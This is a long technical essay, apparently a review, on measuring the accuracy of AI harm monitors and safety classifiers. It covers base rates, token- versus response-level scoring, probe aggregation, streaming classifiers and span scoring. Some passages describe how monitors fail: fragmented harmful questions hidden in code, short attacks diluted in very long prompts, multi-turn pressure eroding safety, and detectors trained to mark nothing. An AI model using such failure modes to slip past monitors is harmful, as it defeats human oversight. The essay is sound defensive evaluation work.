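An error of 0.1 percentage points in *f* triples the estimate or makes it negative. Estimating *f* to within 0.01 percentage points, a fifth of the base rate, would take about 3.8 million harmless outputs with known labels. The method was designed for less extreme cases. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 calibration cases give an interval ten percentage points wide, which is useful when the judge approves 30% of answers but not for estimating a share of 0.05%. Pinterest normally reports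 the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured share or the labels drift too far from those of human reviewers.

The correction also works poorly with weak judges. If *r* equals *f*, the judge is guessing and the formula divides by zero, so *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case. Estimates become imprecise well before that point, because the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(r − f)² (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Other things being equal, a judge with a difference of 0.3 between the two rates therefore gives estimates with about three times the standard error of a judge with a difference of 0.9.

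Finally, the error rates have to apply to the outputs being judged. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes, as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on the true label. Fiedler tested whether this condition holds when one judge grades two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the difference between *r* and *f* for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A company that compares the harm rates of two versions of its chatbot could make the same mistake if its judge recognises one version's harmful replies more reliably than the other's.

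Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, works better when the judge is weak. It starts with the share of outputs that people labeled harmful in the calibration set, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's verdicts on that set and on the main sample. But it needs a calibration set for each model, and at a base rate of 0.05%, a random set of 10,000 outputs would contain only about five harmful ones.

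All these corrections assume that each output has a true label, but experts disagree about how to label some harms. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and other clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies to people in apparent distress. Two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply had a right answer and the clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, this agreement would imply an error rate of 13% to 18%. These were serious and difficult conversations, so the figure is a poor guide to how reviewers would do on ordinary traffic. But a monitor's recall depends on how exactly these kinds of replies are labeled. Two clinicians could therefore read the same audit sample and calculate different recall figures, and there might be no fact about which of them was right.

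### Test sets made of known harm

Recall is much easier to measure on an enriched test set. With 500 harmful cases, the margin of error is at most about four percentage points. But it is recall on those 500 cases, and recall in use is an average over the kinds of harm that occur in use:

recall = sum over kinds of (share of all harm × recall on that kind)

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant harm and 40% of subtle harm. Its recall is about 90% on a test set where 90% of the harm is blatant, but about 57% in real traffic where 70% of the harm is subtle. An evaluator who knew the shares of blatant and subtle harm in real traffic could reweight the test results, but learning those shares requires an audit of that traffic, with all the difficulties described above. Reweighting also can't correct for kinds of harm that are missing from the test set.

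Recall measured on a constructed test set can be too high or too low. Synthetic cases may be too easy, because a model that writes "harmful" examples on request tends to make the harm obvious. Other test sets are deliberately hard, such as OpenAI's mental health test, and OpenAI warns that the error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic". The warning is about how often the chatbot replies badly, but it applies equally to a monitor's recall on such cases. A monitor might do better in use than on a deliberately hard set, or worse if real users have found tricks that the set lacks.

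A monitor's own past flags are the worst source of test cases, because its recall on them is 100% by construction as long as its threshold stays the same. Huang and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which a dataset contains only what a detector accepted, so nobody can identify the false positives from the dataset alone. Official calendars exposed their detector's errors, but harmful outputs have no comparable independent record. User complaints, employee reports and flags from unrelated monitors are the nearest substitutes, and each has gaps.

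Collected cases are still good evidence of a monitor's weaknesses. If a monitor misses 60% of the subtle cases in a test set, it almost certainly misses similar outputs in use, even if nobody knows how many there are. An auditor can then search the unflagged traffic for outputs that resemble those misses and sample them more heavily than the monitor's scores would suggest. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests the monitoring of its internal agents on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

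## Should the token, the response or the conversation be scored?

Named-entity recognition (NER) researchers dealt with inflated token accuracy by scoring whole names, because other programs use the names. Evaluators of a harm monitor should likewise score whatever a flag acts on. If a flag blocks a response, they should count how many harmful and harmless responses the monitor blocked. If it sends a conversation or a user's account to a reviewer, they should count conversations or users. If it redacts text, they should count spans, as in NER.

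As in NER, the base rate depends on the unit being scored. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 responses with a label for every word. About 20% of the words, 29% of the sentences and 44% of the responses are labelled harmful. A monitor that never flags anything would therefore be about 80% accurate by word and 56% accurate by response.

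The unit also matters more than in NER because, if a monitor stops a response at the first flagged token, the user can lose the whole answer to one wrong flag in a thousand tokens. A tagger that wrongly marks one word in a thousand gives its user one wrong name and leaves the correct ones intact.

### How token errors add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each harmless token with probability p, and that its errors are independent. It leaves a harmless response of n tokens alone only if it makes no error on any of them, so

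chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Length of response | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A monitor that correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless tokens would stop 63% of harmless responses of 1,000 tokens. To wrongly stop only 0.05% of these responses, it could flag only about one harmless token in two million.

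Token scores can also make a monitor look worse than it is. If a harmful response has 50 harmful tokens and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each one, its recall is only 10% for tokens but 99.5% for responses, because that is its chance of flagging at least one token.

Real errors are not independent, because whatever causes a monitor to make errors on a response, such as a crime story, tends to affect many of its tokens. At a token error rate of 0.1%, a 1,000-token response has an average of one wrong token. If wrong tokens come in runs of 20, there is only one run per 20 responses, and the monitor stops about 5% of harmless responses, compared with 63% if errors were independent. If it gets every token wrong in a few responses and none wrong in the others, it stops only 0.1%. If each response has exactly one wrong token, it stops all of them. **The same token error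 rate is compatible with any response-level false positive rate from 0.1% to 100%**, so evaluators have to count how many harmless responses the monitor stops.

Li, Sheng and colleagues showed the effect by training classifiers on complete responses, then running them after every new token, as a service would if it checked responses while the model was still generating them. They counted a response as harmful once the classifier had flagged it a set number of times, between one and ten, and they chose that number using separate data.

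| Classifier | False positive rate, complete responses | False positive rate, checked at every token | Recall, complete responses | Recall, checked at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 3.1% | 9.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 98.4% |

The largest model's false positive rate rose more than fivefold. Its errors must still have been strongly clustered, because harmless responses in FineHarm average 216 words, and if each word had an independent 6.7% chance of error, the model would have stopped more than nine in ten of them.

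Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, scored each detector twice, once by its verdict at the final token and once by whether it had flagged any token. On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, ShieldHead's F1 was 0.59 by the first method and 0.33 by the second. The F1 of their own detector, Kelp, fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. They had trained it to treat the first ten tokens of every response as harmless, to give the last ten the response's true label, and to avoid sudden changes in between. Without this training, the same design scored 0.84 at the final token but 0.51 when a flag on any token counted. Final-token scores alone would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

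Some detectors seem to improve when a flag on any single token can stop a response. On MMSafetyBench, a test with images, Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.71. But three other detectors had the same score to within 0.0001. The most likely explanation is that all four flagged nearly every response, since flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.71 when 55% are harmful.

### Very long prompts

Many monitors score every token and then combine the scores into one decision. Kramár and colleagues found that the method of combining them matters a great deal when a text is very long. Their probes read users' prompts, not the model's outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to outputs. The long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of public code, with a coding question or a request for help with a cyberattack added. Except where noted below, the team trained the probes and set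 their thresholds on short prompts alone.

| How the probe combines token scores | False positives, short | False positives, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Average with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Highest score, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest score, default number of heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
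| Highest exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Highest rolling average | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The "highest score" probes have several heads, which each score every token. The probe adds up each head's highest score in the prompt. The highest of 900,000 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 1,000, even if every token is harmless, but the threshold stayed where it was for short prompts, so the chance of a false positive compounds with length. With 20 heads, the false positive rate rose from 1.12% on short prompts to 82.14% on long ones. We would expect this rise if each long prompt contained about 153 independent chances of a false positive, each as likely as on a short prompt. For the version with the default number of heads, the equivalent number is about 27. The 20-head version may have done worse because it adds up more maximum scores,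 each of which grows with length.

Averaging fails in the opposite way, because harmless tokens dilute the score of a short attack. Suppose a probe flags any prompt whose average score is above zero, and each token scores +10 in a 500-token attack and −2 in ordinary code. The probe would flag the attack on its own. In a 900,000-token prompt of otherwise ordinary code, the average is −1.99, compared with −2 without the attack, so the probe misses it. Learned weights help a little by giving suspicious tokens more influence, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh them.

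The averaging probes raised very few false alarms on long prompts, so they would have looked best on a test with only harmless long prompts, whereas using only long attacks would have favoured the probe that flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

Taking the highest score can work well when texts are shorter and more similar in length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of detecting made-up facts in answers of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Taking the highest score had the best average AUROC in all six tests. For one model, its lead over averaging grew from 8 points at the shorter limit to 12 at the longer one. But the probes for cyberattacks failed when a threshold set on short texts was used on long ones, and AUROC doesn't measure that kind of failure.

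### Smoothing the scores

The last row of the table combines the two approaches. The probe averages the scores within a short window, slides the window along the text, and takes the highest average:

score = highest value of (s₁ + … + s_T) / T over all windows of T tokens in a row

This method comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). Kramár and colleagues used ten-token windows and added learned weights within each one. Without those weights, a single token that scores +12 among neighbours at −2 gives a window average of only −0.6, so it is not flagged. Ten tokens in a row at +3 are flagged, however much harmless text surrounds them. The false positive rate still rose from 0.7% to 1.23% on long prompts, because a longer text has more windows.

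The window must be long enough that one stray high score doesn't trigger a flag. The exponential moving average in the table gives half its weight to the newest token and a quarter to the one before, so it effectively covers only a few tokens. It wrongly flagged 13.55% of the long prompts.

The alternative is to train on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with learned weights this way. It wrongly flagged 1.17% of harmless long prompts and missed 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

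Anthropic smooths scores over 16 tokens when it trains the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but in use it takes an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number. It also changed how it trains the probe, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe must score each token as it arrives. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph.

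Anthropic weights each token's training error by e^(score), scaled so that the weights in an exchange add up to one. A token with a smoothed score of +3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, any token with a high score gets a large weight and a large penalty. This suits the system because one flag blocks everything that follows.

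When Anthropic compared versions of the probe at the same flag rate on ordinary conversations, fewer attacks got through with either change than with neither, and the fewest got through with both. The test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how the probe would handle prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

A simpler remedy is to wait for more than one flagged token. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), stops a response only after it flags two tokens in a row as unsafe. If errors were independent and affected 0.1% of tokens, this rule would cut false alarms on 1,000-token responses from 63% to 0.1%. But if errors come in runs of 20, the rule would prevent almost no false alarms.

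Li, Sheng and colleagues instead count flagged tokens anywhere in the response. Raising the number needed to flag a response from one to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. With a fixed count, longer harmless responses are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a harmless response of 1,000 tokens would almost never reach ten flags, but one of 10,000 tokens would do so about half the time.

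### Sentences or tokens?

Checking sentences instead of tokens gives a monitor fewer chances to be wrong and more meaning to judge each time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions and that checks on complete responses come too late. Its monitor checks the response so far before releasing each new sentence, and the language model writes the next sentence during the check. An average response in the paper's tests has 160 tokens in 16 pieces. At ordinary speeds, the checks add 36 milliseconds in total, compared with 576 if the model had to wait for each one.

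They tested monitors on five datasets. Averaged over all five, SentGuard and two versions of Qwen3Guard did as follows:

| Monitor | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, trained to judge tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, trained on complete responses | 77.9% | 18.5% |

SentGuard is better on both measures, but much of its advantage seems to come from training on partial responses, perhaps more than from the unit it scores. Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete responses only. This version made its checks at the same points, but on WildGuardTest it caught 61.3% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 88.7% for the version also trained on partial responses.

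False positives also accumulate across sentence checks. If SentGuard's errors were independent, a false positive rate of 7.4% over 16 checks would mean a rate of about 0.5% per check. A 1,000-token response would have about 100 checks, so SentGuard would stop 38% of harmless responses of that length.

Li, Sheng and colleagues trained the Streaming Content Monitor, an alternative to SentGuard, on FineHarm. It scores every token and usually stops a harmful response early. Its largest version caught 97.2% of harmful responses and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with SentGuard's, which look worse, because they come from a different dataset and SentGuard's 90.5% counts only what it caught within two sentences.

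FineHarm is also an easy test in one respect. Li, Sheng and colleagues used a language model to label each sentence, then dropped every harmless response with a sentence the model labeled harmful. This removed about 45% of the harmless responses, probably the ones most likely to cause false alarms, so the monitor's false positive rate would presumably be higher on a natural sample.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 74.5 out of 100 for the same monitor on three other sets of responses. Flagging every response would give an average F1 of about 70 if those sets have the harmful shares given earlier for SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0.

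The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because FineHarm's token labels are derived from sentence labels. When the language model classified a sentence as harmful, Li, Sheng and colleagues labelled all its nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and its other words as harmless. They had tried two ways of finding the harmful words directly, but neither gave reasonable results. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) faced the same difficulty with a test set that marks only the sentence where harm begins. Such a sentence usually opens with neutral words, so the paper treats the exact first harmful token as undefined. Even if a monitor runs on every token, there may be no correct label for each token to score it against.

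When the Streaming Content Monitor and SentGuard are used for blocking, they should be judged by the responses they stop. If 0.05% of responses were harmful, about 2% of the Streaming Content Monitor's flags would be correct, and fewer than 1% of SentGuard's, even if SentGuard caught every harmful response.

### Harm across a conversation

Sometimes even a whole response is too small a unit to score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an attack that splits a harmful question into individually harmless fragments, hides them among the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to put them together. A user can also spread a harmful question over several turns by asking questions that each look reasonable.

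Models can also become less safe over long conversations. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had one language model press three others to answer two harmful prompts. On the first turn, between 85% and 100% of the replies were safe, depending on the model and prompt. By turn 11 the range was 38% to 61%, and by turn 101 it was 15% to 44%. Two prompts are weak evidence about harmful requests in general, but these results show that testing only first replies can greatly overstate how safe a model is in a long conversation.

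A monitor can read a whole conversation and still classify one message at a time. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3 in this way. The classifier receives all the turns so far but labels only the latest message. It is meant to label that message unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harm, even if the message looks harmless by itself. The system replaces a reply labelled unsafe with a refusal. Since each flag blocks a single reply, the reply is still the right unit for scoring.

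A verdict on the whole conversation is more useful for human review. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, labels each dialogue as safe or unsafe and lists the replies that justify each unsafe label, with excerpts. A human reviewer would similarly need one case to decide and the passages to read first. If evaluators counted each reply separately, a monitor that flagged 20 harmful replies in one conversation could be credited with 20 catches, although the reviewer would have found the problem after the first.

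Judging replies without their history can also be useful. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), the grader sees a description of the user's situation but none of the earlier turns, so that the chatbot's earlier behaviour can't influence the grade for its current reply. This works for identifying which replies go wrong, but it would be a poor way to test a monitor meant to detect harm that builds up gradually.

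Conversations are harder for monitors too. The rolling-average probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests missed 8.6% of attacks in short single prompts but 26% of those that developed over several turns. It also wrongly flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about computer security.

False alarms add up over conversations and users just as they do over tokens. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, independently, and a company reviews every user with at least one flag. A user has a 2% chance of review after 20 harmless replies and a 63% chance after 1,000. In practice the errors would cluster among people whose work resembles what the monitor is meant to flag, such as chemists and security researchers. The company could require several flags within a short period, which works like a rolling average over tokens, but it would then miss anyone who needs only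 one harmful answer.

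## Why does exact-match scoring punish near-misses, and does that matter for harmful text?

A system that marks spans can find the right passage but mark it imprecisely, a mistake that isn't possible for a system that gives one verdict per response. Exact-match scoring counts this near-miss as at least two errors, but a complete miss as only one. Manning described the consequences for named entity recognition (NER) in an August 2006 guest post on a research blog.

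### What near-misses cost a tagger

Manning sorted the output of his own tagger on English news from CoNLL-2003 into types of event. The tagger could miss a name, invent one, or give one the wrong label, such as calling Palo Alto an organisation. It could also get the boundaries wrong, such as marking "Unless Karl Smith" as a person in a sentence that begins "Unless Karl Smith resigns", or get both the label and the boundaries wrong.

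| Event | Count | Errors against precision | Errors against recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 4,792 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed name | 118 | 0 | 1 |
| Invented name | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong label | 472 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong boundary | 102 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong label and boundary | 75 | 1 | 1 |

The last three rows are the near-misses, and they make up 649 of the 887 mistakes. A near-miss can count as more than two errors. In one of Manning's examples, the text names a single company, "Smith and Newcomb and Co.", but the tagger marks two people and an organisation called "Co." Exact-match scoring counts this as three false spans and one missed name.

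If each event involves one name, the tagger's F1 is 86.2%. The table compares this with what would happen if the tagger deleted all its near-misses, or corrected them:

| | Correct | False spans | Missed names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 4,792 | 769 | 767 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Near-misses deleted | 4,792 | 120 | 767 | 97.6% | 86.2% | 91.5% |
| Near-misses corrected | 5,441 | 120 | 118 | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

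Deleting the near-misses raises F1 almost half as much as correcting them, even though the tagger finds no more names and its user loses 649 useful hints. This calculation is idealised, because a tagger can't identify its near-misses in advance. But it wouldn't have to separate them from correct names very accurately, since it could delete 491 correct names along with the 649 near-misses and its F1 would still be no lower than before.

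A little algebra shows when silence pays. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (marked spans + reference names)

Marking one more span adds one to F1's denominator, and adds two to its numerator if the span is exactly right. On average, this raises F1 only if the chance of an exact match is more than half the current F1. For Manning's tagger, that threshold is 43%.

A tagger can be almost certain that a name is present and still fall short of this threshold. A comment on Manning's post gives output from LingPipe, a program that finds gene names. LingPipe assigned a probability of 61% to "insulin-like growth factor II gene" and 38% to the same phrase with "human" in front. Marking the more likely version would be worthwhile. But if the program had split its confidence equally among three versions, each would have had a 33% chance, and a tagger with an F1 of 86% would score better by marking nothing.

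Manning found this ironic, because people had adopted F1 to stop systems from scoring well by returning nothing. F1 still prevents that, although a system can raise its score by leaving out doubtful names. Any score that rises with both precision and recall has the same problem. Manning didn't think this undermined a decade of NER research. He thought many measures work reasonably well as long as nobody builds a system to maximise them.

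### One verdict per response

Most of the monitors in the earlier sections give a single verdict on a prompt, response or conversation, so Manning's problem doesn't arise for them. A wrong verdict is either a miss or a false alarm, so no mistake counts twice. A monitor that flags a harmful response because of the wrong sentence still gets full credit, which is appropriate when the flag blocks the whole response. The rule about half the current F1 still applies, but to the probability that the response is harmful, even if the monitor is unsure which words make it so.

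The same problem affects systems that mark the toxic or made-up parts of a response, and exact matching can distort which harms they find. Suppose a test set contains 50 slurs and 50 passages of dangerous instructions, and a monitor detects all 100. It matches the reference exactly for 70% of the slurs, which are single words, but for only 10% of the instructions, because it is hard to say where the instructions begin and end. It therefore has 40 exact matches and an F1 of 40%. If it flagged none of the instructions, it would have 35 exact matches from 50 marked spans and a higher F1 of 47%. A developer who chose between the two versions by exact-match F1 would pick the one that misses half of the harm, and probably the more dangerous half.

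Failing to flag a passage also does more damage in harm monitoring than skipping a name does in NER, which only leaves a database without an entry. If a monitor skips a passage because its exact boundaries are unclear, nobody gets a warning about the response, despite good evidence that it is harmful.

### Detectors that learned to stay silent

Researchers have seen a similar incentive in detectors of hallucinations, which here means statements that a model's source documents don't support. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained language models to list the hallucinated parts of a response. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score was an F1 based on how many characters the marked and reference spans share, so near-misses got partial credit.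 If a response contained no hallucinations, the detector got the full score of 1 for marking nothing.

Even so, the detectors drifted towards marking nothing. The training method adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the average score for all answers to the same case and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the detector gives four answers about a clean response, two of them empty. The empty ones score 1 and the others 0, which become +1 and −1 after the adjustment. Suppose it also gives four answers about a hallucinated response, of which two are empty, one marks the wrong place and one marks roughly the right place. The last scores 0.6 and the others 0, which become +1.73 and −0.58. Over both cases, empty answers average +0.21 and answers that mark something average −0.21. Training therefore favours empty answers, because it is harder to mark a span exactly than to give a correct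 empty answer.

Small slips can make spans even riskier. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, point out that when the reference span is only a few words long, a deviation of one token can cut the score from 1.0 to 0.2. They repeated the comparison with a different model. Both teams used RAGTruth, a set of summaries, answers and descriptions in which people marked the unsupported text:

| Training | Precision (Su) | Recall (Su) | F1 (Su) | Precision (Dong) | Recall (Dong) | F1 (Dong) |
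|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On labelled examples only | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| With the F1 reward | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| With less weight on clean responses | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

In both studies, the F1 reward raised precision by about ten points. In the first, recall fell during training and ended at the same level as with training on labelled examples alone. In the second, recall ended almost five points lower than with labelled examples alone.

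Dong and colleagues also report how often each detector noticed that a response contained any hallucination. After training with the F1 reward, the detector's span F1 improved, but the share of hallucinated responses it missed rose from 14% to 19.5%. It also raised fewer false alarms, so some users might welcome the change. But the span score alone would not show that the detector was missing more hallucinated responses.

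Lowering the reward for a correct empty answer has no effect with the usual training method, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Su and colleagues instead halved the adjusted scores for all clean responses, which recovered about four points of recall. When they removed the division and lowered the reward directly, recall also rose, but precision fell and F1 was lower than with their own method. Dong and colleagues had a larger model comment on the detector's wrong answers and ask guiding questions without revealing the solution. Their detector reached a precision of 67.3 and a recall of 59.8, so a detector can become more precise without returning empty answers more often.

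These experiments concern hallucinations, and a detector of toxic or dangerous passages might behave somewhat differently. But the incentive to mark nothing would be much stronger on real traffic. With a base rate of 0.05%, a monitor that never marks anything would earn an average reward of 0.9995 per response, the same as its accuracy.

### The right flag in the wrong category

Almost three-quarters of the near-misses in Manning's data had the right boundaries and the wrong label. A monitor makes the equivalent mistake when it flags a harmful response under the wrong category, such as harassment instead of self-harm. If the evaluator requires the category to match, this counts as an error even when the monitor scores whole responses.

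Some of these errors are matters of opinion. Manning notes that "Leeds" in "the Leeds stadium" could be the city or its football team. Similarly, a message that urges someone to commit suicide could reasonably count as harassment or as encouragement of self-harm.

If every flag leads to the same block, the category makes no difference to the user. By the last turn of the MultiTurnPSB attacks, for example, nearly all the classifier's errors came from mistaking one kind of harm for another, so exact-category scoring would have made a sensitive detector look poor.

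The category does matter when it determines what happens next. A self-harm flag might show the user a helpline number, while a weapons flag might suspend the account, and someone in distress needs the helpline number, not a suspension. The category also matters when a company publishes how often each kind of harm occurs. Putting one response in the wrong category makes one count too low and another too high, so the double penalty is accurate in this case.

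In *Evaluating Information Extraction*, a reply to the discussion Manning started, Esuli and Sebastiani (2010) defend the double penalty for confusing two labels with very different meanings. For labels with similar meanings, such as the types of name in NER, they suggest also scoring a shared parent label, "entity", under which a person's name labelled as a place counts as correct. For a monitor, the parent label would be "harmful".

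*HalluScope* (2026) does something similar when it trains models to diagnose hallucinations in systems that handle images as well as text. It gives one reward for finding the hallucinated spans and another for naming the type of each span the model finds. Separate scores also make it easier to see what needs fixing, because better category definitions won't help a monitor that misses the harm altogether. But evaluators may have to calculate these scores themselves. Younes separates boundary errors, label errors and combined errors, and notes that seqeval, a standard program for scoring NER, doesn't.

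Categories can be harder to agree on than spans. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of errors that models make when they report what a tool, such as a search engine, has returned. Ten people checked 50 examples each. For answers that gave too much information, the checkers usually accepted the marked span but disagreed about the kind of error. However, the spans were already marked, and accepting a boundary is easier than independently choosing the same one.

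### Where does a bad passage begin and end?

Entity boundaries are sometimes unclear in NER too. Manning found that the annotators of one collection of biology papers had included "human" in a gene's name in one place and left it out in another. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) notes that when the label is right and only the span differs, the user may not experience an error. Some medical datasets list every acceptable span for a name, but this takes so much work that few do it.

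It is often unclear where a hallucination starts and ends. Suppose a model writes that a bridge "opened in 1932 after nine years of work", and both figures are wrong. One annotator might mark the two numbers, another the two phrases that contain them, and a third everything after "bridge". All three have noticed the same mistakes, but no two of their annotations match exactly.

Mu-SHROOM, a SemEval-2025 competition, produced good data on such disagreements. Several annotators marked the hallucinated parts of models' answers in 14 languages, and the official labels contain the characters that more than half of the annotators marked. The competition scored systems by intersection over union (IoU), which is the amount of text marked by both the system and the official labels, divided by the amount marked by either. Two spans of equal length that share two-thirds of their text have an IoU of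 0.5.

One of the competing teams tried the task by hand. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, labelled the English validation set themselves and compared the results with the official labels:

| | IoU with the official labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team member | 0.37 |
| Average team member | 0.43 |
| Best team member | 0.48 |
| The team's best system | 0.57 |

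They describe the system's performance as better than human, but they also suggest two other explanations for the gap. The team members didn't have the same reference texts as the official annotators, and may have followed different guidelines. A person who spots every false statement but marks whole phrases will score badly against annotators who mark single words.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, support this reading. They compared each official annotator with the majority of the others on 154 English answers from the competition's test set. The average IoU was 0.56, well above what the Santa Cruz team's members achieved on the validation set. The team's best system reached 0.61 on the test set, so it was probably about as good as one official annotator.

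Under exact matching, the same annotators' average F1 against the majority was only 0.288. When the reference included everything that any of the other annotators had marked, the average fell to 0.071, because almost nobody's boundaries matched the widest ones. By comparison, the best English tagger in the CoNLL-2003 competition reached 0.888. A hallucination detector with an F1 of 0.3 might therefore be as good as a careful person, but you couldn't tell that from the score.

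Belikova and Rykov also found 6,280 pairs in which two annotators marked different text in the same answer. In 1,403 of these pairs (22.3%), both annotators marked the same number of spans, and one's marks lay entirely inside the other's. These are the clearest examples of annotators agreeing about an error but not its extent. The remaining 78% differed in other ways, such as partly overlapping spans, different numbers of spans or marks in different places. A scoring rule that allowed only for wider or narrower boundaries would therefore resolve less than a quarter of the disagreements.

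The boundaries of harmful text are probably at least as unclear as those of hallucinations. An annotator can often trace a false statement to a wrong name or number, but instructions for making a weapon may consist of sentences that are each harmless on their own. Even FineHarm's word labels come from labels for whole sentences. Slurs and threats are easier to mark, so the difficulty depends on the kind of harm.

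Some errors are omissions, which have no location in the text to mark. *ToolHACE* includes answers that leave out information the user asked for, and Ivanov and colleagues therefore score these only as whole responses. A harmful example would be a medical answer that fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction.

### When strict boundaries make sense

Dropping all boundary requirements would also be a mistake. Esuli and Sebastiani point out that if any overlap counted as a match, a tagger could get a perfect score by marking the entire text as one long name. And some tasks, such as redaction or replacing a wrong figure with the right one, require knowing exactly which characters to change.

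*ToolHACE* sets a fairly strict standard, counting a predicted span as correct only if its IoU with a reference span exceeds 0.75. Ivanov and colleagues chose this threshold because they want detectors to recover each error as a coherent piece of text, which overlapping characters alone don't show.

Strictness is reasonable here because most of the reference spans don't depend on anyone's taste. Ivanov and colleagues created many of the errors by changing a particular value or adding a particular sentence, so the edit fixed the boundaries. Under their instructions for detectors, if the tool returned "Gonzaga" and the answer says the team is Miami, the detector should mark only "Miami". Marking "is Miami" gives an IoU of 5/8, or 0.63, and counts as wrong. A program correcting the answer would need the shorter span.

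But the threshold brings back the incentive to mark nothing. A span with an IoU of 0.7 counts as one false span and one missed span, just like a span in a different part of the answer, while marking nothing counts as one error. *ToolHACE* strengthens this incentive because its span scores cover only the hallucinated responses whose error type the detector identified correctly. Calling a difficult response error-free therefore doesn't lower a detector's span score.

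This makes the span scores hard to compare between detectors. GPT-4o, given no examples, had an average span F1 of 65.8, and ModernBERT-base, a much smaller model that Ivanov and colleagues trained on the dataset, had 65.5. But when each had to identify the type of error in every response, ModernBERT-base had an average F1 of 94.6 and GPT-4o had 65.0.

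## How does partial credit work, and which bad monitors does it reward?

Partial credit is the obvious fix for the problem Manning described, where a system can raise its score by marking nothing when it can't mark a span exactly. It gives a monitor some credit for marking most of a harmful passage. But partial-credit rules differ so much that the same prediction can score 0 under one and 1 under another. Some also give high scores to monitors that flag words at random, flag everything or flag nothing.

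### Rules for partial credit

An early scheme comes from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of competitions in extracting information from text. SemEval, a later series, adapted it in 2013. Lee, in *What are some metrics for Named Entity Recognition?*, explains that it sorts spans into five groups: correct (COR), incorrect (INC), partial (PAR), missing (MIS) and spurious (SPU). A partial span overlaps a reference span without matching it, and earns half a point:

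precision = (COR + 0.5 × PAR) / (COR + INC + PAR + SPU)

recall = (COR + 0.5 × PAR) / (COR + INC + PAR + MIS)

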